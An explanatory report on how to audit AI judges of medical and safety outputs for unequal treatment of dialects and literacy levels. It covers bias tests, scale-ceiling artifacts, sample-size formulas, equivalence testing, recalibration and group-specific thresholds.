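HealthBench covers part of the problem, since one of its seven themes is whether a response suits the user's level of expertise. But developers can lose this when they adapt the rubrics. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues condensed HealthBench criteria from the theme about health data tasks into 29 general ones to use as training rewards. A model also chooses which of the 29 apply to each prompt. If plain wording leads it to choose fewer or easier criteria, patients could get unequal treatment before the judge scores anything.

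Across healthcare, published agreement between automated judges and experts is often high. In their review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues found a median raw agreement of 83% across 13 studies that reported it, with a range from 66% to 96%. In ten that reported Cohen's kappa, the median was 0.78. The lowest kappa, 0.59, was for the judge in *DischargeSim*. These figures come only from studies that reported agreement, so judges in general may do worse.

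A judge's measured agreement with humans can depend heavily on the choice of human standard. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Another judge's kappa on a task about medical concepts fell from 0.78 to 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts. Good agreement on well-written test cases may therefore not carry over to the way patients write.

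Agreement between models and human annotators also depends on the criterion. *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on eight measures of medical answers. The models did well on scientific consensus and grammar but struggled with empathy and the extent of possible harm. Difficulty judging the extent of harm is a particular concern for health literacy, since a vague instruction that is harmless to one reader can be dangerous to another.

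Very few researchers have looked for unequal treatment by the judge. Of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review, 36 did not test for bias and only one tested for demographic bias. Thirteen studies had no human validation, and the rest had a median of three human evaluators. None examined whether the judge had, or properly used, information about the individual patient.

### The two-step bias test in MedJUDGE

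MedJUDGE, a proposed set of requirements for medical judges, includes a two-step bias test. The first step checks whether irrelevant changes affect the scores, and the second checks for errors that could harm patients. The last column of the table shows how many of the 49 reviewed studies tested for each bias.

| Step | Bias | Test | Pass mark | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order | Present the same content in different orders | Under 5% score variance | 3 |
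| 1 | Format | Use different scoring scales | Under 5% variance after conversion | 0 |
| 1 | Length | Correlate scores with length, controlling for quality | r below 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | Demographic | Change race, gender or socioeconomic status in equivalent cases | None given | 1 |
| 2 | Severity | Score known errors, from minor to life-threatening | None given | 0 |
| 2 | Self-preference | Attribute the same content to different models | None given | 2 |
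| 2 | Change over time | Repeat after guidelines or models change | None given | 0 |
| 2 | Specialty | Repeat in different medical specialties | None given | 2 |

A judge that fails any part of the first step should not be used. The testing required in the second step depends on the risk. For research and teaching, auditors run the tests where feasible. If the judge's output can affect patient care, even indirectly, the judge must be tested for every bias that MedJUDGE classes as critical, such as demographic bias, before it is used. If the output directly informs care decisions, an outside party must also audit the testing.

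Li and colleagues describe the pass marks as starting points that still need validation in clinical tasks. The pass mark for length looks too lenient for health literacy. A judge passes if its scores have a correlation of 0.19 with response length. If those scores have a standard deviation of one point, and responses to plain questions are one standard deviation shorter than responses to technical ones, the responses to plain questions will score about 0.19 points lower because of length alone. That is more than the literacy gap in *MIRA*.

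Health literacy is not on MedJUDGE's list of biases. Adding it to the demographic test would not be enough, because that test uses equivalent cases, and a plain question and a technical one may need different responses. An auditor could instead combine the severity test with the crossed design. They would remove the same warning from a plain response and a technical one, pair both responses with each version of the question, and compare the drop in the judge's scores with the drop in the clinicians' scores.

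## Designing an audit, and the false findings it must guard against

A badly designed audit can find bias in a judge that treats every group the same. Scores that reach the ends of the rating scale and faulty test material can both cause this error, and both are easy to miss because a larger sample only makes the false result seem more certain.

### When a rating scale runs out

Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 to 5 and adds 1 point to any response that cites a medical authority, no matter who asked the question. An auditor compares this bonus in two groups.

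| Group | True score without citation | True score with citation | Recorded score with citation | Recorded bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Reference | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

The judge rewards citations equally in both groups, but the reference group's scores had less room to rise. The auditor subtracts the reference group's measured bonus from the focal group's, a calculation called difference-in-differences, and wrongly concludes that the judge rewards citations half a point more in the focal group.

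A false difference can also appear when the averages are further from the top of the scale. Suppose the true averages are 3 and 4 before the bonus, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The bonus then pushes half of the reference group's scores past 5. The recorded bonuses are about 0.92 and 0.68, a false difference of almost a quarter of a point.

The bottom of a scale causes the same problem. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots encourage users' one-sided emotional attachment to them, found this with real judges. Two judges scored the same conversations, but one almost never gave a 0. It scored the control conversations 1.207 on average, compared with 0.289 from the other judge. That left less room between the control conversations and the ones meant to provoke the behaviour. Of 24 differences between the two kinds of conversation, one was negative under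 the first judge and eight under the second. The judges still ranked the chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), so checking the rankings would have missed the problem.

Rounding to whole numbers can also create false findings. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in questionnaires about invented Indian people, and tested whether a combination such as "Muslim" and "woman" had an effect beyond the sum of its parts. To check their method, they built 150 artificial datasets in which no combination had such an effect, and tested 738 combinations in each. The method averaged 0.09 false findings per dataset when answers could take any value. When they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, it made at least one false finding in 20% of the datasets, although they had designed it to do so in 5%.

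A more common method did far worse, with 66.1 false findings per dataset. It flags a combination of identities that lies further from the average than either identity alone, but this can happen when the separate effects simply add up. For example, if "woman" adds 3 points of anxiety and "Muslim" adds 4 points of depression, adding the two effects puts a Muslim woman 5 points from the starting point by Pythagoras' theorem, which is further than either identity alone. Auditors should compare the effect of a combination, such as a dialect and low health literacy, to the sum of the separate effects.

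On any bounded scale, an auditor can first count how many scores in each group are at the top and bottom. If there are many, the auditor can fit a Tobit model, which treats a 5 on a five-point scale as "5 or more" and estimates the effect on an unbounded scale. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a pair of studies on changing people's attitudes with AI-written scenarios, used this check. For one question in the first study, under 1% of people chose the top answer, and the Tobit model only changed the estimate from 0.12 to 0.13. In the second study, the scenarios raised the share of people at the top of the scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones.

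Tobit models assume that the hidden scores follow a normal distribution, which may be wrong for a judge that uses only a few whole numbers. Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data*, propose an estimator for ordered categories instead. Splitting the scale into "safe" and "unsafe" only partly avoids this problem. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) points out that each split gives just one of the possible effects, and a five-point scale can be split in four places.

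Auditors can also calculate the effect on several scales. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026), which tested whether gains on a benchmark carried over to real data, measured them in percentage points, in log-odds and as a share of errors removed. The gap between benchmark and real data was positive on all three scales, but the share of the gain that failed to carry over ranged from 60% to 80%. A difference between groups that changes sign from one scale to another is weak evidence of unequal judging.

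### Truncated answers and a false language gap

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a language gap that came entirely from a software setting. Ballı asked language models to write a true and a false answer about each of 500 Turkish texts, then asked three judges which answer was more faithful to the text. On one measure of these choices, the judge GLM scored 0.64 in Turkish and 0.96 on an English benchmark.

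The 32-point gap looked real. It first appeared with 50 texts and appeared again with 500, where the 95% interval was 0.60 to 0.68. GLM's developers had apparently trained it on little Turkish, which could explain the gap. In a controlled test, GLM scored 0.61 when the model DeepSeek wrote the answers and 1.00 when Gemini did, so Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's writing in particular.

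Then he read the answers. His program had limited both the judges' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers to five tokens (pieces of words). That was enough for a verdict of "A" or "B" but cut the answers off after about two words. In 81% of cases, the supposed false answer was the start of a polite phrase, such as "of course". In another 12%, it was identical to the true answer, so the judge had nothing to choose between. Gemini's answers had gone through a different part of the program, which had no such limit.

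| Measure, for DeepSeek's answers | With the fault | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Usable false answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of false answers | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM's score on the choice measure | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| How often GLM picked the true answer | 84.5% | 99% |

The larger sample, the explanation and the controlled test all used the judges' verdicts, and none involved examining the texts. The comparison was also weak because the English answers came from an existing benchmark and were not translations of the Turkish ones. The two languages would therefore have had different questions even without the fault.

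The fault also distorted a real bias. DeepSeek preferred the version with a bullet point 43% of the time when the Turkish answers were one or two words long, and 81% of the time when they were 16 words or longer. An auditor could have mistaken this effect of length for an effect of language.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items for each combination of language, writing model and prompt before calculating anything. If a share $p$ of the items is faulty, the number needed to see at least one faulty item with probability $C$ is

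$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty rewrite, a reader must check 13 items if 30% are faulty, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. Twenty items are enough to catch a collapse like this one, but not a fault that affects one rewrite in fifty. Checking them helps only if the reader knows the language or dialect.

Software can catch some faults without a reader. Ballı made false versions of 50 Turkish sentences by changing a number in each, and deliberately left 20 unchanged. Comparing each version with its original found all 20. The same comparison would catch copies and missing text in dialect rewrites, but not changes in meaning.

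### Choosing the groups and the smallest gap that matters

An audit starts with a written list of groups and a rule for assigning cases to them. Questions in Hindi are easy to identify, but classifying a question as African American English requires either a minimum number of dialect features or a label from the person who wrote the question.

The auditor then sets the smallest gap that would matter, based on how the verdicts are used. If a live filter handles a million harmless questions a month from the focal group, each extra percentage point in the false-alarm rate blocks 10,000 more of them. A one-point gap might be tolerable in a filter for rude language but far too large in the rate of missed overdose advice.

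General cut-offs cannot replace this decision, because the same judge can pass one and fail another. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used several when they compared judges' toxicity ratings with human ones on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 20% of their combinations of judge and prompt had an average bias above 0.2 points, but 97% had an average absolute error above 0.5 points.

The auditor should choose the groups, the gap to look for and the tests to run before seeing any verdicts. This step is easy to miss. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges react to the wording of their instructions, set two of its four accuracy thresholds after the results were visible, so it treats those two as descriptive only.

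### Collecting natural cases and running DIF

The next step is to collect questions that people in each group really asked, along with the answering model's responses. Experts then label how harmful each case is without seeing the judge's verdict. Having two experts label each case independently is worth the extra work because it allows the second-rater check for regression to the mean.

The sample needs enough safe and enough harmful cases from each group. Detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% with 80% power takes about 430 safe cases per group. The audit in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had only 48 responses per condition, so the intervals around its error rates were wide. Its reference labels also came from a language model, and the paper concludes that a decisive test would need more truly negative cases and labels from another source.

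Harmful cases are rare in ordinary use, so an auditor will want to collect extra ones. The auditor should not draw them from cases the judge itself flagged, because that sample would exclude every harm the judge missed and make any judge look perfect at catching harm.

The judge should see each case in a fresh conversation, with the same model version and instructions throughout. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how an earlier score left in the prompt affects the judge. They gave eight older models 20 fixed texts, sometimes with a note saying that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score, which was randomly chosen from below 4 out of 5. The note clearly lowered the average score from seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Telling the judge to ignore the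 note didn't reduce this effect in the one combination of model and task where they tried it, but it did improve accuracy in a separate test on company data with human labels. If one group's responses go through more rounds of revision, leftover scores could create a gap that has nothing to do with the group.

After collecting the expert labels and the judge's verdicts, the auditor runs the Mantel-Haenszel procedure and a logistic regression with an interaction term, matching cases on the expert labels. Any flagged difference needs further investigation, because the focal group's borderline cases may be more serious than the reference group's within the same stratum, and only an experiment can hold the case constant.

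### Paired rewrites and their controls

In the experiment, each case appears in several versions. The dialect version shows the total effect of the rewrite, and the other versions help to explain it. Suppose a judge flags the following shares of 1,000 harmless cases:

| Version | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Original in standard English | 10% |
| Original, judged a second time | 10% |
| Informal paraphrase in standard English | 12% |
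| Dialect rewrite | 15% |

The repeat shows how much verdicts vary by chance. JudgeSense's main measure accounts for this by subtracting a judge's consistency on repeated prompts from its consistency on reworded ones. Here the informal paraphrase accounts for 2 of the 5 extra points, which leaves 3 for the dialect. Random typos can serve as another control. If the same model writes both the paraphrase and the dialect version, any general reaction to machine-written text affects both and cancels out.

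The auditor also needs evidence that the experiment could detect bias if it existed. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of language models that assess résumés, notes that studies rarely confirm this. To check, the auditor can copy the judge's instructions, add a rule to be stricter with the dialect, and run the same analysis. If the analysis misses this deliberate penalty, its failure to find one in the real judge is weak evidence that none exists.

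### How many pairs to test

Only pairs with two different verdicts count in McNemar's test, so the sample size depends on how often verdicts change and in which direction. Let $p_1$ be the share of pairs in which the judge flags only the dialect version, and $p_2$ the share in which it flags only the standard one. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of pairs is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_1+p_2}+0.84\sqrt{p_1+p_2-(p_1-p_2)^2}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

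If the shares are 8% and 4%, the numerator is (0.679 + 0.289)² = 0.937 and the denominator is 0.04² = 0.0016. This gives about 590 pairs, in which the auditor would expect about 47 changes in one direction and 24 in the other. The correction of 1 from the earlier McNemar example raises the number of pairs to about 635.

| Changes in each direction | Significance level | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
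| 8% and 4% | 5% | about 590 |
| 8% and 4% | 1%, for a Bonferroni correction across five dialects | about 870 |
| 6% and 4% | 5% | about 1,960 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes more than three times as many pairs. Safe and harmful cases each need the full number, so an audit of both kinds of error in one dialect needs about 1,180 pairs, 590 for each.

A small audit can detect only extreme bias. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), a study of questions about Mexican regulations, had 98 paired cases. By its calculation, six verdicts would have to change, all in the same direction, for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

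Judging the same pairs repeatedly doesn't solve this. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 usable scores from only 20 texts, so they based their intervals on the number of texts. Ten dialect rewrites of one question likewise provide much less evidence than ten different questions.

### Reporting errors, intervals and equivalence

An audit should report false alarms and missed harms separately because a single rate can hide or reverse a real difference. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the share of truly good outputs rises from 63% in an old version of an AI system to 65% in a new one. The judge passes 90% of the old version's good outputs but only 87% of the new version's, and it passes 5% of bad outputs from both. The overall pass rate falls from 58.55% to 58.3%, so a 2-point improvement looks like a small decline. Similarly, a judge that is slightly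 harsher on the group with safer responses could make that group's responses appear more dangerous.

Average scores can also mislead when a system acts on a cut-off. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, the note about an earlier score lowered Gemma-2-9B's average by only 0.07 points, but the share of texts that reached the acceptance score of 4 fell by 5.7 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's average fell by 0.25 points, but its acceptance rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Gemma presumably had more scores just above the cut-off.

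Statistical tests on a judge's raw scores can produce false positives even when the judge agrees closely with people. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that, for many measures of agreement, false positives were most likely when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. A plausible reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a tiny constant bias becomes statistically significant.

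Intervals show how much an audit has established. If 590 pairs give 47 changes in one direction and 24 in the other, the net gap is 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 6.7. The judge almost certainly treats the versions differently. But if the smallest gap that matters is 2 points, the audit has not shown that the difference is that large, because the interval includes smaller values.

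To claim that the judge is fair, an auditor needs an equivalence test, which requires a separate sample size calculation. If 4% of pairs change in each direction, the true gap is zero, and the auditor would need about 430 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is below 4 points, or about 1,710 pairs to show that it is below 2.

### A disclosed procedure for judges of students' work

*Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges* (Assuncao, 2026), published on 14 July 2026, describes an audit design that combines several of these steps. It is for judges that grade students' written work and help decide whether a student has mastered a subject or moves up. The design is meant to detect judges that undervalue answers written in African American English or second-language English, or answers that use unusual but valid reasoning. The disclosure reports no results.

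The judge scores every answer as it would in normal use, without seeing the students' group labels. Separate software then adds the labels and calculates the standardization index, matching answers on human ratings of competence. It sorts score gaps into classes A, B and C only where the judge scores the focal group lower. The procedure also gives the judge pairs of equally competent answers in different varieties of English, and checks that the focal group's answer doesn't score lower by more than a set tolerance.

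The judge can be approved only if humans labelled the evidence, the pairs are real rather than synthetic, no gap that affects decisions is flagged, and the test of pairs finds nothing. Auditors can use synthetic pairs to look for problems, but a clean result on them doesn't count towards approval. This precaution is sensible because synthetic dialect can differ greatly from real speech, and it would also have blocked an approval based on Ballı's truncated answers.

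An audit designed for student scoring would need two changes to work for a safety judge. First, it must flag gaps in both directions. The only adverse error for a student is a score that is too low, but a judge that is too lenient can be more dangerous to someone asking a medical question than one that is too strict. Second, it should require the judge to pass an equivalence test. The rule that no flags may appear makes small audits easier to pass, because they rarely have enough data to raise a flag.

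Hiding group labels from the judge has limited effect when the text itself reveals the group, because the judge can still react to cues such as dialect. Hiding them mainly ensures that the audit measures the judge as people encounter it, and that nobody can make the judge pass by giving it special instructions for the groups under test.

### What to do after a flag

People should first read the cases behind the flag, mixed with unflagged ones so that they don't know which are which. Some flags will come from faulty cases. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) repeated its analysis without the cases where its annotators thought the answer marked correct was wrong. Every main difference kept its direction, but two, of 47 and 45 percentage points, were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.083 for both). Reporting both analyses lets readers see how much the findings depend on the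 doubtful cases.

Reading the questions that show differential item functioning (DIF) may not reveal its cause. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for features that distinguish benchmark questions with DIF between AI model families from those without it. Two language models checked the questions for ten planned features without knowing which questions had DIF, and none of the features met the study's criteria. The largest difference was 9.6 percentage points, on questions about space or time, but it shrank to 0.8 when the other model labelled the questions. Human experts might have noticed more, but an auditor should be suspicious of a neat explanation if a second reader doesn't find the same pattern.

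If the cases do share a feature, the rubric may be at fault. In CoMPASS, the judge that almost never gave a 0 had probably applied a rule written for one group of criteria to all seven. A clearer rule could fix that, but clarity alone does not ensure agreement with people. Han and Kim made judges agree more with each other without detectably increasing their agreement with people. The revised rubric needs to be tested against human labels on new cases, because the old cases influenced the revision.

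Recalibration uses a small set of trusted labels to correct the judge's scores. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, warn that uncorrected scores can reverse the ranking of AI systems, and recommend checking the correction in each setting where people use the judge. Arawjo's software applies a related method, prediction-powered inference. Suppose a judge flags 12% of 1,000 responses, and experts label a random 100 of the 1,000. In that sample, the judge flags 12 responses and the experts flag 7, so the corrected rate is 12% minus 5 points, or 7%. If the judge and experts disagree on nine of the 100, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 13%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of labels. The software requires at least 15 labels.

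This correction fixes a benchmark's average but does not change individual verdicts. It also does not measure DIF, because two groups with different shares of harmful cases will need different corrections even if the judge has the same error rates for both.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a remedy that needs no group labels. They measure how much a judge's scores move when irrelevant features such as formatting change. They then pull all scores toward a central value and add random noise, which puts a mathematical limit on how often such a change can move the scores by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores still correlated 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

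The method is less helpful for unequal treatment of groups than it sounds. Adding noise that averages zero leaves a constant penalty on a dialect in place. Moving scores closer together reduces the penalty, but it reduces real differences in safety by the same proportion. The guarantee also covers only the cases in the test and changes no more disruptive than the ones tried.

When no correction works well enough, human reviewers can decide some of the cases. A live system could have a model paraphrase each case, run the judge on both versions, and send the case to a reviewer if the verdicts differ. This catches unstable verdicts in any dialect without identifying anyone's group, but it misses cases where the judge is wrong both times. Reviewing only the cases the judge flags would help people who are wrongly flagged but would not catch missed harm, so reviewers should also see a random sample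 of the cases it passes.

### Retesting after every change

An audit applies to one version of a judge. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested this with models that decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. It repeated the audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 requests to models from five providers. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later, although it still had the same name. When providers replaced a model, its successor had the same bias, but the size and form of that bias were significantly different.

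Providers gave between zero and six months' notice before they changed or withdrew a model. Facchini therefore recommends recording which model version produced each response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. An organisation that can't find out when its judge changes could run a fixed set of cases every week.

The size of that set depends on what it has to detect. A small set can reveal a large change in overall strictness, because such a change moves most scores in the same direction. A change in how a judge treats two groups is much harder to see. Twenty pairs are far too few to detect a gap of 4 percentage points, so a new version needs the full set of paired rewrites as well as the quick check.

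### The objection to group-specific correction

The most direct remedy for uniform DIF is a separate flagging threshold for the focal group. In the 800-response example, the judge's odds of flagging a response were 1.80 times as high for the focal group. A threshold that divided those odds by 1.80 would cut false alarms on clearly safe responses from 10% to about 6%, but it would raise the share of clearly harmful responses the judge misses from 10% to about 17%. In that sample, the focal group would receive about 4 more clearly safe responses, 15 more borderline ones and 13 more clearly harmful ones.

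The group might reasonably refuse such a trade. Lowering the reference group's threshold instead would give that group more false alarms. If the DIF is non-uniform, moving a threshold can't equalise both kinds of error.

A deeper objection is that the system must know or guess who is asking. Assuncao warns that making a judge aware of group membership creates fairness and legal risks. Guesses will often be wrong, as GPT-4o's guesses about students' first language were. People whose writing doesn't match their group would get the wrong threshold. Two identical responses could receive different verdicts because of a trait the judge was supposed to ignore. If the expert labels used to make the correction were biased, the system would apply that bias to every future case.

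Supporters of separate thresholds can answer that a single threshold isn't neutral when the same score means different things in different groups. This argument is most convincing for languages, because a system can detect the language of a question without guessing anything about the person. Separate thresholds also reduced the differences between 23 languages by 61% on average, though users could get a more lenient threshold by mixing languages. For race, religion or sexuality, the system would have to store or infer sensitive information about each user to apply separate thresholds.

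Developers can avoid much of this conflict by using group labels only while they build and test the judge. Kim, Choi and Kim's filters applied the same threshold to everyone, and they treated dialects almost equally once 1% of their training text was in dialect.
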